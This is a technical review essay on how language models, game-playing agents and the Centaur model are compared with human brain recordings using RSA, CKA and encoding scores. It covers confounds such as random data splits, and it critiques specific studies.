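Geometry can also be compared without a regression. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart each pair of sentences lies in the model, does the same in the brain, and correlates the two lists of distances. If sentence $i$ produces activity $x_i$ in the model and $y_i$ in the brain,

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert\big).$$

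Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares arrangements. Take the matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per sentence, and subtract each column's average. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

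An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a model has two units, one that tracks whether an act is kind and one that tracks whether the sentence concerns a wallet or a friend. A brain has two voxels (small blocks of tissue) that track the same two things, but the second voxel responds three times as strongly as the first.

| Sentence | Model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| She returned the wallet | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
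| She thanked her friend | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
| She stole the wallet | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| She insulted her friend | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

A regression can predict the brain perfectly by tripling the second unit, so the encoding score is 1. The RSA score is much lower, at 0.56, which is the correlation between the model's and the brain's distances over all six pairs. Returning and stealing the wallet are 2 apart in both systems, but returning the wallet and thanking a friend are 2 apart in the model and 6 apart in the brain. CKA is $160/(\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{1312})$, or 0.78. The topic affects this brain's responses much more than the kindness of the act does, and the encoding score does not reflect that at all.

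RSA and CKA have their own weaknesses. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports simulations in which two vision systems classified objects in qualitatively different ways but still got high RSA scores, because other properties of the images varied along with the categories. Differences in model size can also make comparisons misleading. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, applied RSA to 23 language models and found that larger models and those with more training data were more similar to fMRI recordings. But López-Cardona and colleagues cite an encoding study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and whose researchers found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once they accounted for width.

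### The early scores and their shortcuts

Much of the excitement about these comparisons dates from 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter text predictor, matched the recordings best. In one dataset, it explained 100% of the variance not attributed to noise. The researchers suggested that the brain might also be optimizing for next-word prediction. Models with random weights also scored well above chance, which some took as a sign that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like.

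Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the same three datasets and found simpler explanations for the earlier results. They focused on one where people read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain image taken after each sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both. fMRI signals change slowly, and images taken a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. A regression could therefore predict the brain image for a test sentence well just by identifying which passage the sentence came from.

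To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language, only a smooth pattern over time for each passage, unrelated to the pattern for any other. With random splits, these features predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the dataset's two experiments. When the researchers kept whole passages together instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers best rather than worst.

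The rest of the analysis used these stricter splits. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for essentially all the brain activity that the untrained GPT2-XL could predict. A transformer with random weights can make these predictions because its activity still reflects both properties.

For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added static word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context. Length, position and static vectors together accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. Word senses and sentence structure added less than 10 percentage points in each. GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the total variance before any correction for noise. On recordings of people listening to stories, it did no better than chance.

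These datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues allow that context might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, a larger follow-up by the same group, again traces influential results to random splits and finds that position and word rate are competitive with trained models as predictors of brain activity. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses encoding models himself, agrees in *Open reviews* (2025) that random splits undercut core results of the 2021 paper. Many other studies did not use random splits.

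Parra's results partly address this objection. Parra ran the same analysis on three transformers trained on protein sequences instead of text, and the resemblance to the brain disappeared. So the architecture and training to fill in gaps are not enough, and the model has to learn from language. But a protein model has learned nothing about English words, so this control can't show whether the resemblance comes from word meaning or something more complex. Parra also found that scores fell by up to 0.4 after switching off the model's information about word order. This could mean that sentence structure matters, or it could be the length and position effect again, since a model's position signals help reveal how long a sentence is.

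### Scores that survive without the brain

If a resemblance to the brain is real, training should be able to increase it. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) tried this with three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The experiment used 627 sentences from the reading dataset that Feghhi and colleagues examined, with brain data from the language network, the regions that respond most consistently to language. Rahbar pooled the brain data across participants and reduced it to its 128 main directions of variation. The models continued learning to predict the text, with an added loss of $1 - \text{CKA}$ that pulled one layer's arrangement of the sentences toward the brain's.

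In the smallest model, CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.34. Rahbar put the noise ceiling at about 0.54 by comparing two halves of the participants, so the model appeared to have come much of the way to the ceiling. Rahbar also trained some copies of the model toward shuffled brain responses, which matched each sentence with the wrong response, and others toward random noise of the same size as the responses.

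| Training target (160-million-parameter model) | CKA with the real recordings | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.10 | 74.1% |
| Real recordings | 0.34 | 74.5% |
| Shuffled recordings | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Random noise | 0.31 | 73.6% |

The shuffled recordings produced nearly the same score as the real ones. Across the three sizes, the real recordings added between 0.03 and 0.07. That difference was statistically reliable, so the models did learn something specific to the brain, but it was a small part of the total score. The grammar test checks whether a model prefers the correct sentence in a pair, and none of the differences in the last column is significant.

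The invented example above shows how a mismatched target can score well. If we swap the brain's responses to the second and third sentences, its response to stealing a wallet is paired with the model's activity for thanking a friend, yet CKA is still 0.78. The average over all 24 ways of pairing responses with sentences is 0.52. Four items can differ from one another in only three independent ways, and the model and the brain each use two of them, so they must overlap under any pairing.

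If two unrelated targets each use $k$ directions to arrange $n$ sentences, their CKA is about $k/n$, so researchers can calculate this baseline before training a model. For Rahbar's target, this baseline is $128/627$, or 0.204, and a shuffled copy of the recordings scored exactly that against the original. With 256 directions, the score was 0.409.

However, it applies to comparisons between two such targets and is not a minimum score for a model. Pythia scored 0.10 without being trained toward the brain, well below 0.204. Rahbar therefore treats the jump to 0.31 as a separate, generic effect that any target of this kind produces. Perhaps the loss mostly teaches the model to spread the sentences out more evenly, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

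This is one small study by an independent researcher, on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Rahbar also measured CKA on the sentences used in training, so the scores are weak evidence about new text. A CKA of 0.34 is hard to interpret without the score for shuffled brain recordings. This shuffled control is easy to run, and the lesson probably applies to other work, including comparisons between two language models.

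### Shared words or shared computation

If a model still predicts brain recordings once the shortcuts are removed, the model and the brain may process a sentence in similar steps, or they may both represent what the words mean, whatever steps they use. Yang and colleagues designed their three-language study to separate these possibilities. They kept each run whole when splitting the data, to avoid the problem with random splits.

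Yang and colleagues first replaced mBERT with FastText, a set of static word vectors. FastText matched the brain recordings as well as mBERT or slightly better in all three languages. It should have done worse if the brain's resemblance to mBERT came from the way both combine words in context. The researchers then compared mBERT's layers and found that most pairs predicted most brain regions about equally well, even though the layers' geometry differed. Which layer best predicted a region also followed no consistent pattern across languages. Earlier studies, by contrast, had reported that deeper layers best predict regions further along in language processing, as if the model and the cortex processed a sentence in the same order.

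Context did improve the match somewhat. mBERT's last layer explained variance that its input layer did not in 46 of 416 brain regions, and the input layer added nothing to the last layer in any region. These 46 were not especially the regions that neuroscientists associate with context. The test may also have put mBERT at a disadvantage, because the story was simply told and the model received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. fMRI is also slow, and studies with faster recordings have found a clearer order among layers. Still, the simplest interpretation is that much of the match comes from word meanings, which persist across layers while the model does other processing with them.

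Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used a much stricter test, L-PACT, on recordings from electrodes in or on the brain and from magnetic sensors outside the head. To pass, a model must meet four criteria. It must predict held-out activity better than simple baselines and control features. Its pattern of similarity across brain sites must resemble the pattern among the sites themselves. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, must worsen prediction most at the sites that should depend on that information. Finally, the scores must approach the level of agreement between brain recordings.

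None of the six models passed any of the test's four parts. The controls, which included the model's own features shifted in time and random features with similar timing, could account for all 146 final comparisons. Jia also checked that the test could be passed. An artificial signal passed every part, and in one dataset the brain's activity on one run matched its activity on another as the second part requires.

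That check failed in another dataset, where one person's brain did not reliably match another's. Only 35 of 414 comparisons in the prediction stage had a positive raw score, so the models mostly failed to predict these recordings even before the controls were applied. Studies with better data or features do get positive scores, so the L-PACT result is weaker evidence about them than the count of 146 suggests. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the controls keep real information about language, and Jia acknowledges that they may absorb genuine similarity.

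Neuroscientists also lack a standard for telling whether a language model shares a mechanism with the brain or only correlates with its activity, because they have no agreed sequence of processing stages for language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts this with vision, where they already knew such a sequence and could check a network's layers against it.

### Making models less like the brain, or more like part of it

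The studies so far mostly measure a model as it is. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead removed the model's resemblance to brain recordings and examined what else the model lost. They attached a small predictor of brain activity to a language model and trained the two against each other. The predictor learned to use whatever in the model's activity tracked the recordings, while the model learned to make the predictor fail. The model also kept training on the text, so its ability to predict words stayed about the same. A comparison model went through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order.

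The researchers did this with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, using brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. They tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and reasoning. Overall, the models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did significantly worse, but results varied between settings. With GPT-2, the effect just missed significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other. When the researchers averaged over all the settings, no single area of language showed a significant drop.

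This is good evidence that what models share with the brain is useful for language, but it doesn't show that the shared part is a computation. A brain recording made during reading reflects which words the person read and how they fit together. Training a model to remove everything that predicts the recording will therefore also tend to remove information about words and grammar, which the language tests measure. The comparison model loses less of this information because scrambled recordings give it nothing to remove. A fairer test might remove from the comparison model an equal amount of information about the text that has no particular connection to the brain.

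Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain recordings better, and these beat the comparison models in every setting. That seems to conflict with Rahbar's flat grammar scores, but the comparison models differed from the brain-trained ones in two ways at once. Their recordings were scrambled, and their predictor was adversarial rather than cooperative. The brain-trained models also didn't always beat the models they started from.

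The brain has partly specialized systems for tasks such as finding one's way, handling numbers and thinking about other people. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that leans toward one of these tasks predicts the matching brain system better. From each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers made six "experts": sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. They made one set by instruction alone and another by fine-tuning on text from each domain. They took most of the matching brain regions from a database that pools thousands of fMRI studies.

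For each brain region, the six experts were ranked by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. By chance, the matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5. Its average rank was better than that in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly better in 12. The clearest case was Llama with instructions only, where its average rank was about 1.9.

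To test simpler explanations, the researchers tried instructions to be an expert in typewriter restoration, fine-tuning on pirate English, and lists of vocabulary from each domain with no instruction. The lists are the most important control because static word vectors explain so much elsewhere. The real experts matched their regions better than these controls in seven of nine comparisons. Both exceptions involved Qwen, the model whose experts differed least in what they wrote.

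The effects are tiny. Across all 62 participants, the matching expert's correlation exceeded the others' by between 0.0006 and 0.0014, and accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed. But the direction is consistent, and the result is harder to attribute to word meaning in general. An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the distinctions must already have been there after training. The instruction probably brings out certain content. A social expert gives more weight to who feels what about whom, and brain regions that respond to such things become easier to predict. The results don't establish whether the model handles that content as a person does, and none of the six domains is about reward or moral judgment.

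### Moral judgment, and the missing choices

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) is the study most closely related to values. The researchers used existing fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was from 1 to 4. The scenarios included harm and purity violations, both intentional and accidental. The researchers tested whether language models' activity predicts brain activity during such judgments, and whether further training can make the two more similar.

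Researchers fine-tuned models from the BERT family on everyday moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark, on brain recordings, or on both, in 450 training runs. They then computed brain scores as correlations, without dividing by a ceiling. The largest model, DeBERTa, scored 0.271 before fine-tuning and between 0.237 and 0.273 afterward, depending on the method. RoBERTa fell from 0.173 to between 0.144 and 0.156, and BERT fell from 0.217 to 0.213. No method significantly improved the scores. Adding brain recordings didn't make the models more accurate on ETHICS either.

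The starting scores of roughly 0.2 are doubtful evidence that the models already share something with human moral judgment, because the models scored no higher in regions linked to moral reasoning or to thinking about other minds than in visual regions. Karpov and colleagues included the visual regions as a control, expecting no gain there. Since people were reading text, the visual cortex would respond to how much text there was and when it appeared, and the models may have been predicting that response.

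The failure to improve is also weak evidence. The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers call for more recordings of moral reasoning. Brain activity probably does differ between moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites imaging studies in which concerns such as care and loyalty activated overlapping regions but produced distinguishable patterns. Researchers could compare the distances between those patterns with the distances between a model's representations of the same concerns. Only one of the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed is about moral judgment. It comes from this same team, and no direct follow-up seems to have appeared.

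Nearly all the other recordings come from people listening to stories, reading, or watching films and pictures, and many analyses keep only the language network. These studies give much less attention to the regions that neuroscientists connect with reward value, such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Yang and colleagues did look at the whole brain, and found that mBERT predicted activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and two parts of the striatum. But their participants listened to *The Little Prince* without making any choices, and those regions also help with following a story.

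Researchers have compared game-playing networks and Centaur with brain recordings of people making decisions, but none of those decisions were much like whether to return a wallet. To study the passenger's honesty this way, researchers would have to scan people deciding whether to hand in the money. A language model given the same situations would then have to predict activity in the valuation regions better than sentence length, word vectors and shuffled recordings do. Even a good prediction would not show whether the model uses the information that predicts brain activity when it makes a choice.

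## Game-playing networks trained to copy people

When someone plays a video game in a brain scanner, researchers can record every button press along with the brain activity. They can train one network to copy those presses and another of the same design to do something else, then see which better predicts the player's brain activity. Existing language models rarely allow such a controlled comparison, because they usually differ in size, data and design at once.

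### Four players of one game

Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models of brain*, scanned four people playing Shinobi III, a 1993 game in which a ninja fights from left to right toward a boss. The players had practiced at home for 7 to 27 hours, and each then provided five to seven hours of usable scanner data. One player rushed ahead and killed enemies with jump kicks and sword strikes, while another preferred to walk and attack from a distance.

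Kemtur and colleagues trained a separate network on each player by behavioral cloning. Each network took in frames of the game and predicted which of 128 button combinations the player was pressing. On sessions left out of training, each clone picked its own player's exact combination 62 to 68% of the time, while clones of the other players matched it about 35% of the time. The researchers put chance at 0.8%, or one in 128, but people mostly go right in this game, so always guessing a common combination would easily beat that.

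They then ran recordings of each player's game through two clones, the player's own and whichever of the other three best predicted that player's actions, and fitted an encoding model to each. For the four players, their own clone predicted brain activity significantly better in 6%, 35%, 37% and 26% of the 444 brain regions. The gains were mostly in the motor, somatosensory and visual cortex.

So a network that copies a particular person does become a better model of that person's brain, but there is a fairly mundane explanation. A clone learns from the screens its player saw as well as the buttons they pressed, and someone who walks sees different screens from someone who runs. Better predictions of a person's button presses should also help predict activity in their motor cortex. Kemtur and colleagues found that the clone predicted brain activity better than pixels alone or real button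 presses alone in about 85% of regions. But the clone carries both kinds of information, so it could outperform either one without adding anything new. A better test would combine the other player's clone with the person's real button presses and check whether the person's own clone still predicts their brain activity better.

Frontal and parietal areas involved in planning showed little of this benefit, although the researchers had expected some. They suggest that long practice had made the play automatic. Prediction was also poor in regions below the cortex, including the striatum, because this kind of scan picks up little signal there.

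Both networks in this comparison learned by imitation, so the experiment shows that it matters whom a network copies. Researchers would have to vary the training objective to find out whether copying works better than other ways of learning.

### One small network, several objectives

In *What is a good model for brain encoding in a videogame task*, Paugam, Lajoie and Bellec (2024) tested how well different networks explained the brain activity of five people playing Super Mario Bros. A network trained to classify photographs explained 5.9% of the variance, compared with 5.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning to play the game and 4.8% for one trained to predict the next stretch of video. But the photograph network was trained on over a million varied images and the others only on Mario, so its lead could easily come from its data.

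A follow-up from the same group, *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (2026), controlled for much of this. It used about 15 hours of brain recordings from each of the five players. The researchers took one small design, with four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and about 620,000 parameters, and made four kinds of copy:

- The reinforcement learning copy earned reward for moving right and scoring points, and lost it for taking time and dying.
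- The imitation copies, one per player, predicted which of six buttons that player would press next.
- The vision copy learned to reproduce the internal features that the photograph network computed from Mario frames.
- The untrained copy kept its random weights.

On new runs of familiar levels, reinforcement learning explained the most variance, followed by imitation, vision and the untrained network. This order was statistically reliable for nearly every player and layer, but the gaps between training objectives were less than one percentage point. A reviewer for the journal eLife read the plots as showing 6 or 7% for the untrained network, with training adding only one or two points. The photograph network did no better than the untrained one this time.

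Brain maps from different networks for the same player correlated at 0.97 on average, compared with 0.62 for maps from different players using the same network. The map therefore depended much more on the person in the scanner than on what the network had learned. Prediction was best in the visual cortex, especially its early areas, and in the dorsal attention network, a set of regions that direct the eyes and attention around a scene. The researchers had expected networks that choose actions to do especially well in sensorimotor areas, but they didn't.

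Reinforcement learning's narrow lead is hard to attribute to the reward. The networks had the same design and played the same game, but the reinforcement learner may have trained on more of it. It generated its own frames, starting from random points in every training level, while each clone learned from one person's recordings.

The study's best evidence for imitation is that as the clones got better at predicting a player's presses during training, they also got better at predicting the player's brain activity, with a correlation above 0.7 in four of the five players. But any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, whatever the reason. When the researchers compared game levels after training, the correlation dropped to between 0.15 and 0.27 in most players. The brain scores of the clones and the reinforcement learner also rose and fell together from level to level,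 with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. The scores therefore seem to have depended mostly on what was on the screen, and little on how well the network copied or played.

The eLife reviewer also pointed out that nobody measured how similar the networks were to each other, for example with CKA. The objectives may all have led to much the same features, or the features may have differed and the regression was flexible enough to predict brain activity from any of them. The brain scores fit both explanations, so they don't show whether imitation changes the inside of a network.

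### The two unseen levels

The researchers kept two of the game's 22 levels out of training. Every network predicted brain activity much worse on these levels. Reinforcement learning did best on average, followed by the untrained network and then the clones. However, the clones beat the untrained network in the brain's early visual areas and dorsal attention network. The vision copy often did worse than always guessing the average signal.

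Training made the clones better at predicting presses on at least one of the new levels, but the reinforcement learner got no further through either level than it had before training. Yet the reinforcement learner predicted brain activity best, while the clones did worse on average than networks with random weights. A network can evidently get better at matching people's actions without getting better at predicting their brain activity.

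The study's title attributes the collapse to training networks from scratch, but the untrained network collapsed too, and it had learned nothing from the other twenty levels. The eLife reviewer therefore suspects that the regression caused the collapse, possibly by overfitting. Another reviewer disagrees, because the regression was fitted without the unseen levels or the ordinary test runs, and suspects that the two levels were unusual or that the analysis contains a mistake.

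Blaming the regression still seems reasonable. The ordinary test runs came from the same twenty levels as the runs used for fitting, so the regression could learn to associate particular backdrops with particular patterns of activity, which would help only on familiar levels. Shared passages inflated scores in the reading experiments in a similar way. Unusual levels could also have contributed, since there were only two unfamiliar levels and the results on them differed considerably.

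The reviewer who doubted the regression also worried that the networks may not have finished learning. The study reports no learning curves and doesn't compare the networks' game scores with the players'. If the networks copied the players poorly, their brain scores are weak evidence of how good copies would score.

Even a perfect clone of this design would see only 16 frames at a time, or about a quarter of a second of a game that shows 60 frames a second. It could represent a pit just ahead, but it could not remember that the player had ignored every coin since the level began, which is the kind of evidence one might use to infer what a player wants. The Shinobi clones had a memory, though the researchers trained it on stretches of only a second and a half.

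### Agents that never saw a person play

Networks trained without human data can test whether imitation is what makes a network brainlike. If it is, they should match the brain poorly. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned six people for four and a half hours each as they played three Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. They used a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Its training included no human play, but when a player steered left, the network tended to assign left a higher value than right.

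The network's hidden layers predicted activity along the dorsal visual stream, the route from visual to parietal cortex that guides movement. In five of the six players, these layers predicted activity better than pixels, button presses, a Q-network trained on a different game, or an autoencoder, which learns only to compress and reconstruct the screen. The Mario researchers object that the regression used all of the Q-network's layers but only one of the autoencoder's, so the gap may be exaggerated.

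Cross and colleagues also compared the geometry of representations in the network and the brain. In Pong, they labeled the positions of the ball and paddles by hand. Moments with similar positions had similar representations in both the brain and the network's later layers, even when the pixels were not especially similar. In Enduro, changes in weather and daylight recolor the whole screen without affecting how one should drive. Parietal regions tended to match the network features that did not respond to these changes. The network and the brain therefore share structure that represents where things are and which visual changes don't matter for playing.

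*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) extended the approach to 23 people and three Q-networks of increasing skill, which were again trained without human data. The players differed widely at Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball to break bricks.

| Player | Average Breakout score | Frames used in training | Memory of earlier play | Prediction of brain activity |
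|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | – | – | – |
| Baseline Q-network | 43 | 60 million | No | Good along the dorsal stream |
| Ape-X | 470 | 800 million | No | About the same as the baseline |
| SEED | 768 | 40 billion | Yes | Better than both |

Ape-X played Breakout about eleven times as well as the baseline but predicted brain activity hardly any better. SEED's improvement was largest in the parietal and premotor cortex, and it came mainly from the layer that follows its memory. This suggests that memory explains the improvement more than skill does, but SEED also trained on fifty times as many frames as Ape-X and received its most recent reward as an input, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

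It does show that the best predictor of these people's brain activity was an agent that had never copied anyone and played far better than they did. Any game player has to track the ball and work out where to move. A network can learn to represent these things from people's button presses or from the score, much as we would expect from the argument from hard tasks.

### Large models read the same games

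Two studies from 2026 compared game-trained agents with much larger models that had learned mostly from human text and images. Both used recordings of people learning simple grid games, in which colored squares stand for objects and players must discover the rules by trial and error.

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, gave games in text form to large reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out their reasoning before answering. The best models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more. But people solved 75% of the levels, and the models solved between 11% and 65%. After winning, some models also replayed the winning route exactly, even when they had already written down a shorter one.

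To compare the models with the brain, Botos and colleagues fed them text descriptions of the games that 21 people had played in the scanner. The strongest models' activity correlated with activity in visual cortex at 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement learning agent's correlation was below 0.015. In parietal, frontal, motor and striatal regions, the gap was smaller but similar in proportion. The regression also included the button presses, the identity of the game and level, and the time, so these can't easily account for the gap. A language model with random weights did only about as well as the game-trained agents, so the advantage depended on training.

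The tenfold lead is small in absolute terms because it is measured against a score near zero. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variance, although the researchers could not estimate a noise ceiling because the games never play out the same way twice. The models were given only text, but that text listed the color and grid position of every object. Visual cortex responds to what objects are present and where they are, which helps explain why the models did best there.

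Several controls suggest that the match came from the models' representation of the current scene. Botos and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the last word of input, before it had chosen an action or reasoned about one. Cutting the history of play to a tenth of its length barely changed the scores, and neither did giving the model more hints about how such games work. Shuffling the moments within a level lowered the scores considerably. The researchers conclude that they measured a shared representation of the game state and did not capture what the brain does when it learns or plans.

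Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, showed models the actual frames from recordings of 32 players. With no instructions, a vision-language model reached an average correlation of 0.029 across the cortex. EMPA, a program that infers a game's rules and plans with them, reached 0.013, and a Q-network reached 0.005. But EMPA contributed only eight numbers per moment. The vision-language model still scored 0.021 when it was also reduced to eight numbers, which is a fairer measure of its lead over EMPA. The Q-network contributed only a summary of which actions it took, without its hidden layers, so its score is weak evidence about what such networks represent.

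When Oota and colleagues asked the model to analyze the scene or choose a move, the average correlation rose to 0.047. The gains were roughly twice as large in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions as in early visual cortex, though one visual region gained more than several frontal ones. An instruction to identify hazards and objectives helped nearly as much, while scrambled words and questions about color helped less or not at all. This is the best hint in these studies that information about goals matters to the correlation, but it is only a hint. The effects of single instructions varied between models, and the researchers decline to attribute them to particular kinds of content.

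The large models' success is hard to attribute to imitation because, although they began by learning to continue what people wrote, they also differ from the game agents in size, data and almost everything else. Oota and colleagues' action models allow a more controlled comparison. They belong to the same family as the main vision-language model but were trained further on recorded sequences of actions in software and games, and some of this training was a form of behavioral cloning. Their overall brain scores did not differ significantly from the vision-language model's.

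### Looking for the player's goal

Cross and colleagues looked most directly for reward value. For each screen a player saw, they took the Q-network's value for the action it rated highest, which was not always the action the player chose, and looked for brain activity that tracked this value. They found it in premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area, which help prepare movements, in all six players for Enduro, five for Pong and three for Space Invaders. Earlier work on simpler choices had also implicated the supplementary motor area in valuing actions. But the network's value also tracked activity in primary visual and motor cortex, so part of the match may reflect whatever on the screen made a quick move worthwhile.

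Botos and colleagues' models predicted activity in the striatum, but this is weaker evidence about reward than it sounds, because the models' input text included the score and the outcome of the last attempt. A model that represented those items could predict activity in a brain region that responds to winning without valuing anything itself.

These experiments can't easily show whether a network represents the player's goal or only what is on the screen, because nearly everyone who plays Mario is trying to get to the right without dying. When all the players want the same thing, a network that represents only pits and enemies will predict their brain activity about as well as one that also represents wanting to survive. None of the researchers altered a network's representation of a goal to see whether its play changed as a person's would, so matched function remains untested.

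Games could provide a better test. Kemtur and colleagues mention that Shinobi players may change strategy over time, sometimes favoring speed over health, or abandoning certain power-ups and later returning to them. Researchers could ask one person to play for speed in some runs and for safety in others, then find moments in the two kinds of run when the screen and button presses are nearly the same. If a clone with a long enough memory could still predict how the player's brain activity differed between those moments, it would have learned something about what the player was trying to do.

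## Centaur, a model trained on ten million human choices

Centaur is a single language model trained to predict the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, many of them about learning from reward. The game-playing clones, by contrast, each copied one person, and nearly all of those people wanted the same thing. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) report that Centaur predicts people's behavior better than psychologists' own models do. They also found that training on choices alone made its internal activity more predictive of people's brain activity, including in two regions that neuroscientists connect with reward. If that result means what it seems to, copying behavior can bring a model closer to some of what produces that behavior. Critics have disputed both findings.

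### Turning experiments into text

Binz and colleagues first built a dataset, Psych-101, from experiments with public trial-by-trial records. They rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each document covers one participant's whole session. A typical document describes two slot machines that pay out points, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and pressed B again and got 1. In other experiments, people remember letters, predict the weather from tarot cards, choose between lotteries or pick the odd one out of three objects. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

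The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters that had already learned to continue ordinary text. They froze all of its parameters and added small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to its layers. Where a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha\, X L_1 L_2.$$

$L_1$ reduces the input to 8 numbers, $L_2$ expands them again, and $\alpha$ scales the result. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it has 64 million entries, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ together have 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters add about 105 million parameters, an increase of 0.15%.

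Centaur's training was a form of behavioral cloning. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice, so the instructions and outcomes served as context. That context included the points participants won, but the training did not reward Centaur for winning points. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

### Predicting new people and new tasks

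To test the model, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants. They scored predictions of these people's choices by negative log-likelihood, the same loss used in behavioral cloning. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are small theories psychologists build for particular tasks.

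| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. It beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or reason did no better than the original, so Centaur's improvement came from training on human choices rather than from extra training in general.

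The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, though, because each used one set of parameters for everybody. Psychologists normally fit such models to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur could adjust to a person as it read their session. The 0.98 for three slot machines is also partly due to the setup, because the researchers took the cognitive model's parameters from a task with two machines, while Centaur had trained on tasks with two machines and with more than three.

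Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six experiments from outside Psych-101. One was the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did in all six, though in one the difference was not significant.

Transfer to unfamiliar experiments seems to depend on the size of the model. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had not trained on Psych-101. A model can therefore become very good at predicting people in familiar experiments without learning much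 that carries over to new experiments.

### Spaceships and brain scans

The main brain comparison used the two-step task. In its usual version, the player chooses one of two spaceships. One flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. On arrival, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

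Psychologists use the task to separate two ways of learning. Suppose a player takes the first ship, lands on the blue planet by the rarer route and finds treasure. A model-free learner raises its estimate for the first ship by a fraction of the reward prediction error, and becomes more likely to take that ship again. A model-based learner knows where the ships usually go and switches to the second one. It values a ship by averaging over the planets it might reach:

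$$Q(\text{ship}) = \sum_{\text{planet}} P(\text{planet} \mid \text{ship})\, V(\text{planet}).$$

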